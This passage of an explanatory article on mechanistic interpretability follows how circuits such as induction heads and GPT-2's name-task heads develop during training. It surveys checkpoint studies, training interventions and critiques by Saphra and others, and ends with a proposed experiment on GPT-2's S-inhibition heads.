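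Repetition in the training text also affects induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues selected text to vary how many passages contained a repeated word pair, while keeping batch size and context length fixed. More repetition produced stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when they appeared. No induction heads formed when only 30% of passages contained repeats. They also did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room for repetition.

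In artificial data, whether the heads formed depended largely on how often a pair of tokens recurred and how reliably the first token predicted the second when it recurred. This is unusually direct evidence that a regularity in the text produces a particular component. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure these two properties in GPT-2's own training text.

### How circuits for particular tasks develop

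A circuit can keep changing after a model has learned its task, as happened with the heads in the original Pythia-160m run. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked such changes in features instead of heads, at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. It used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that shares one list of features across all the checkpoints but learns a separate output vector for each feature at each checkpoint. A vector close to zero means the feature is absent at that checkpoint.

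Some features existed before training, but most of the others began to form around step 1,000. By then, the loss had fallen close to the best that single-word or word-pair statistics allow. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after one would expect the first induction heads. This delay can be consistent with induction heads forming early, because one head can take part in many features, which can continue to develop after the head has its basic role.

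Ge and colleagues also examined sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first. Features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" formed later, and three features each made the largest contribution at different points in training. On this task and the name task, a few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance throughout training. The name-task experiment covers only one layer, so it doesn't show the order in which that circuit's steps formed.

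Trott describes an experiment that tested the same heads at each checkpoint of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. At about step 1,000, the model began to use context to tell an ambiguous word's meanings apart, as when "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. At the same time, two heads in one layer began to attend from the ambiguous word to the word that shows its meaning. Removing these heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, but only after the ability had appeared. The effect was weaker in larger models, where the ability was spread across several heads.

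Another approach is to train a model on the task alone and see how small a circuit will do. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the name task to sequences like "John Mary Mary", to which the right answer is "John". With one layer and one head, the model gave each name a probability of about 0.5. With two heads, it was always right. If m stands for the right name and j for the wrong one, the first head writes roughly m + j and the second roughly m − j. Their sum is

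(m + j) + (m − j) = 2m

so the wrong name cancels out. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit is more complicated because the same weights have to serve many other tasks.

The toy task is also much easier. It has six names and 60 possible sequences, and every training batch included all 60, so the model was not tested on unseen sequences. GPT-2 has to find the names at varying positions in ordinary sentences. Still, the result gives more reason to doubt that DistilGPT-2 fails the name task simply because it has too few layers.

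### Measuring how heads specialise

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, developed a way to follow heads through training without first guessing what they do. It measures how precisely a head's weights must be set to keep the loss low. Hold all the other weights fixed, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings of the head that change the loss by less than ε. The coefficient is

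λ = −lim_(ε→0) log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

Suppose a single weight w raises the loss by w², and the allowed settings are those that raise it by at most ε. These settings lie within √ε of zero, so halving ε shrinks their range by a factor of √2, and the coefficient λ is 1/2. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, the range shrinks less and λ = 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss has λ = 0. A higher coefficient means the head's weights must hold more information.

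The volumes are impossible to compute for a real head, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimate λ by sampling settings near the current ones:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled settings − current loss)

Here n is the number of text samples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss. The method assumes that the current weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of heads more than the values.

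The researchers applied the method to transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. These models first learn word pairs, then longer common sequences, and then develop previous-token heads and finally induction heads. The heads had similar coefficients at first and later diverged. When the researchers grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves alone, the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour. Induction heads ended with low coefficients, as expected for a simple rule. Second-layer heads with high coefficients had memorised many common sequences.

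Computing the coefficient on a different kind of text from the training data also shows what a head has specialised in. Induction heads 1.6 and 1.7 had almost equal coefficients on general text, but 1.6's was higher on computer code. Removing 1.6 did the most harm where the repeated pattern involved punctuation and special characters.

The same comparison showed that some heads changed function during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler sequences. As training went on, the coefficients of several first-layer heads fell on this text relative to ordinary text, which suggested that the heads were losing some of the sequences they had memorised. Path patching supported the idea that they had started to supply information to the second layer instead. By the end of training, head 1.5 could close a single bracket with little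 input from these heads, but it relied on them for nested brackets or quotation marks.

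## What a history of learning can and cannot explain about a prediction

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, thinks that studying only finished models leads people to believe plausible stories about them. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, she compares such studies to biology before Darwin. Europeans once thought a bird that fed a cuckoo chick was being a gracious host, because they didn't know how the cuckoo's habits had evolved.

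A tidy structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, useful early in training but not now. It may also be a side effect that was never useful. A researcher who finds such a structure is likely to assume that the network uses it. Saphra thinks this kind of mistake is easy to make with language models because they work so differently early and late in training.

Circuit researchers observe a model's parts and also remove them to measure the damage. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* argues that removal can mislead too. Suppose a head is useful early in training, but the model later develops a better method that doesn't need it. By then, other parts may have come to cancel the noise the head adds. Removing the head upsets that balance and lowers performance, so the head looks essential even though it is no longer useful. Researchers could also make the opposite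 mistake and dismiss a head because removing it does no harm, even though the model could not have reached its final state without it.

Saphra therefore wants evidence from training as well as from finished models. Either kind can be observational (the structure and the ability both exist), correlational (models with more of the structure have more of the ability) or causal (changing the structure changes the ability). In her 2023 essay, she mainly asks researchers to repeat their analyses at several checkpoints. She accepts that causal claims need experiments, and that a finished model is enough to show some things, such as which inputs activate a neuron.

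Some experiments on GPT-2 don't fit the noise-cancelling explanation, though it is still possible. For example, exchanging the outputs of three S-inhibition heads between prompts usually switches the name GPT-2 predicts. Damage alone might make the prediction less certain, but it would be unlikely to produce the other prompt's answer so reliably. These heads carry information that the trained model uses, whatever they did earlier in training.

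An odd structure may also have a use, rather than being left over from training. Head 10.7 looked like a quirk of training until McDougall and colleagues found its function, using ordinary text rather than training checkpoints.

### Neurons that outlived their use

Saphra's favourite example, which she also gave in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), comes from networks that classify images. Many neurons in these networks respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to the others. The neurons that respond most to cats look like what the network uses to recognise cats.

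Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. They then added the index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = usual loss − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective neurons. In one network, the penalty raised accuracy by over 2%. In another, it cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and cutting selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation could not have shown this. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that trained with it, so it can't show whether a network needs to learn such neurons.

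That left the question of why networks learn selective neurons. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger image network, ResNet-50, through 90 passes over its training images. Selectivity jumped during the first pass, then fell over the next few in the early and middle layers. Penalizing selectivity strongly from the start did lasting harm to accuracy. When the penalty began after one to five passes, the network did almost as well as normal. They suggest that selective neurons are a crude shortcut that the network relies on before its layers have learned to do different things.

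Part of the early harm may come from any large disturbance during the first passes, since strongly rewarding selectivity at that stage also hurt. Selective neurons also weren't "vestigial" in the last group of layers, where they remained important throughout training.

Several experiments together support calling the neurons in the early and middle layers vestigial. Ablation had shown that selective neurons in the finished network matter less than randomly chosen ones. Checkpoints showed when the selective neurons arose, and the penalty gave evidence that the network depended on them at first. This history explains why the neurons exist, but showing that they had lost most of their importance required testing the finished network. Calling a head in GPT-2 vestigial would require the same kind of test.

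### Two proposals for a science of training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, extend the criticism to circuit research in general in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They say that most of this research describes a model's computations without explaining why they developed. They accept that explaining a single output is useful, for instance to a company that must answer for its product. But an account of training would apply to every model the same process produces, not just to one set of weights. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a run with another seed or at an earlier checkpoint.

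For the name task, the November 2026 study that counted heads in five retrained copies has partly filled this gap. GPT-2 needs three heads where its copies need two, and no existing account of training predicts that difference. The result also shows why the right level of detail depends on the question. Biderman and colleagues argue that if a neuron's role changes between runs, a description that names the neuron records an accident rather than a stable phenomenon. This is a good objection to a general claim about how language models handle names. But if someone asks why GPT-2 preferred " Mary", the accidents of OpenAI's single run are part of the answer.

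Other critics doubt that a science of training is possible, because they think training is too complex and random. Some think engineers can keep fixing problems as they appear, or that safety work can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that partial theories can be useful, since researchers can already predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict other properties the same way, then change them during training, and eventually design training to produce them.

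Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a mathematical theory of this kind, which they call learning mechanics. Its starting point is the rule that changes the weights θ at each step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇L(θₜ)

where L is the loss and η the learning rate. Nothing in this rule is hidden, so the difficulty lies in working out what it does to millions of weights over many steps. The theory mostly aims to predict overall quantities. One success concerns the best value of η, which normally changes as a network gets wider. Theorists found a way to scale a network's other settings so that it stays nearly constant, and engineers can now tune a small model and reuse the value in a large one.

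Simon and colleagues propose that learning mechanics play the role of physics in the study of neural networks, and mechanistic interpretability the role of biology. Interpretability researchers identify meaningful parts, such as induction heads, which give theorists something definite to explain. Learning mechanics would explain how those parts form. It would also test assumptions that interpretability researchers take for granted, such as that features are directions in activation space, or that a small subset of a model's parts is responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues relied on the second assumption when they looked for a name circuit.

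Simon and colleagues concede that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Even if it could predict that heads for tracking repeated words will form, someone would still have to examine GPT-2 to find that head 8.6 helps steer attention away from " John". Much of the theory also has yet to be developed. Its best-understood examples are far simpler than GPT-2, and the researchers list a precise definition of "feature" as an open problem.

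### What a learning curve leaves out

A record of training doesn't identify which parts of the model produce an output now. A loss curve, for example, averages over every token in the text. If a model learns to choose the right name, and this lowers its loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, the average falls by only 0.0002, too little to notice. For this reason, Barez and colleagues warn against treating a smooth curve as evidence that no abrupt change occurred. A sudden change in the curve doesn't identify a particular part either. In some controlled experiments they describe, many heads developed induction gradually, and only their combined effect was sudden.

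Knowing when an ability emerged has similar limits. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads in three models with about a billion parameters each. Most of the heads that performed induction at the end of training had appeared within roughly the first 1% of it. That count leaves out early heads that later stopped performing induction, but the study also searched for induction heads afresh at each checkpoint. The early and final circuits had only about a third of their combined heads in common, and some of the strongest early heads were missing from the final one. If the two circuits were the same size, half of the early heads would have dropped out.

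Other parts of a circuit can change along with the heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined how Pythia-1b makes verbs agree with their subjects. At first, a head in layer 15 is mainly responsible for carrying the subject's number to the verb. Later, a head in layer 13 takes over, the neurons that worked with the old head switch to the new one, and the circuit uses fewer neurons. An accuracy curve would show only that the model learned agreement early and kept it. Similar curves also don't show that two runs work alike inside, since the Pythia-160m runs with similar accuracy needed anywhere from one head to five.

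### Five kinds of evidence about " Mary"

In the running example, all the evidence except the patch has to come from substitutes, such as OpenWebText and the Stanford copies.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training-text statistics | How often the name that occurred once is the right continuation | Whether GPT-2 learned this, and by what method |
| Loss curve | How well the model predicted text overall at each step | Whether and when it learned to choose between names |
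| Series of checkpoints | When the preference for the right name appeared, and which heads carried it at each stage | What caused the heads to form |
| Patch in the final model | Which activations affect the choice now | Why GPT-2 developed this method |
| Intervention on training | Whether a kind of text or a structure affects how the ability forms | Which parts produce " Mary" in OpenAI's weights |

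Suppose a search of OpenWebText for sentences like the example found that the name mentioned only once came next in 95% of them. A model could then lower its loss by learning this pattern. But the count would be the same whether the model avoids the word " John" or the position where it first occurred. Only patching showed that GPT-2 uses both and relies more on position.

The idea of training sentences "responsible" for " Mary" is also ambiguous. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between the sentences that matter on average when the model is retrained with the text in a new order and those that mattered in the actual training run. The two sets can differ because text that comes later in training has more influence on the model.

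Researchers could learn more than a loss curve shows by running both the name test and the patching experiments on each checkpoint of the Stanford copies. If the S-inhibition heads always formed just before the preference for the right name, that would suggest a connection but not prove one, since both might depend on some other change, such as the formation of induction heads.

Of the five, only the patch directly tests how GPT-2 itself chooses " Mary". Researchers have to change the training to find out why the heads developed.

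### Changing the training and testing the result

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment on BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In some of BERT's heads, attention links grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These attention patterns appeared abruptly around training step 20,000, and soon afterwards BERT became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

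To find out whether the first change led to the second, they added a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is based on the highest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ suppresses the attention patterns and a negative one promotes them. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Guessing would score 0.5 on the grammar test.

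| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the attention patterns lowered the grammar score, probably not just because it made the model worse overall. Promoting the patterns raised the loss even more but left the grammar score where it was (second row). The timing also suggests that the patterns contribute to grammar. When Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues varied how long the suppression lasted, the patterns formed at different times, and grammar still improved after they formed. If the suppression lasted too long, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened.

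The researchers conclude that the patterns are necessary for handling complex grammar. The scores support a weaker claim, because a model without the patterns still did much better than guessing. The researchers also acknowledge that the penalty may have changed something closely tied to the patterns as well as the patterns themselves.

Comparing models without intervening on them would have missed the connection between syntactic attention and grammatical ability. The two did not correlate across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Saphra suggests the natural differences between the models may have been too small to matter.

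A structure that correlates with a behaviour does not necessarily produce it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) removed attention patterns from 180 small models that could apply either a hierarchical or a linear rule to unfamiliar sequences. Removing one type of hierarchical head made the models follow the hierarchical rule less, as the head's label suggests, but removing another type made them follow it more.

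### Interventions on models closer to GPT-2

Other experiments have changed the training text of models that, like GPT-2, predict the next token. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the text that produces induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated the influence of each training passage z on a head as

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f

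Here f measures how well the head performs induction, L(z) is the loss on the passage, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients are with respect to the head's own weights only. The result estimates how much f would change if the passage counted for slightly more in training.

They then retrained the models to check the estimates. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, while repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random passages had little effect. The influential passages were full of repetition, such as computer markup and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". The models' ability to learn from context increased or decreased along with the strength of the heads.

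The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the passages had been removed or repeated. The passages therefore mainly affect when induction heads form, while the training text as a whole pushes the model to form them. Calling any one passage the cause of an induction head would overstate its role.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) changed the training objective instead of the text, ignoring the model's errors on tokens it could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text. The model's accuracy at copying random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. Ignoring the same number of random tokens did not explain the reduction. The model still learned to use examples in the prompt for tasks whose answers it couldn't copy from there. So the link that Chen, Luo and Pan found between induction heads and learning from context may not hold for every kind of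 in-context learning.

### What an equivalent for GPT-2 would need

Nobody has yet done such an experiment on the name circuit. Its S-inhibition heads would be a good target, because patching them has a large and well-understood effect. Based on the experiments above, a study would need to:

1. Train several copies of GPT-2 on OpenWebText with different seeds, saving checkpoints often.
2. Weaken the training signal for the heads in some of the runs. One way is to ignore errors wherever the next token is a name and an earlier name has already been repeated. Another is to penalise attention from that point back to the repeated name.
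3. Give other runs an equally strong change that should not matter for this task, such as ignoring errors on the same number of other names.
4. Measure the heads and the behaviour separately at each checkpoint, using patching for the heads and the logit difference for the choice of name. The loss on ordinary text would show whether the change had done general damage.
5. Start and stop the change at different times, to see whether the ability to choose the right name moves with the heads.

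The second step requires marking names and their repetitions throughout the training text, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had to label the grammar of Wikipedia. The last step would take less compute with what Barez and colleagues call forked runs, in which several continuations start from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor. The Stanford checkpoints could serve as starting points once someone has found out when the S-inhibition heads form in those models.

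A smaller trial is also possible, using Adhikari's toy model of the name task. Adhikari has already worked out what both heads in that model do, but not when in training they take on those roles.

If the models learned to choose the right name late whenever the heads formed late, and the control runs were normal, the heads would very likely be part of how such models acquire the ability. If the models instead learned it on time without the heads, researchers would have to patch the altered models to find out what had replaced the heads, because a normal score would not show this.

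Either result would apply to the copies. A researcher would still have to intervene on OpenAI's weights to show that GPT-2 itself relies on its S-inhibition heads when it predicts " Mary".
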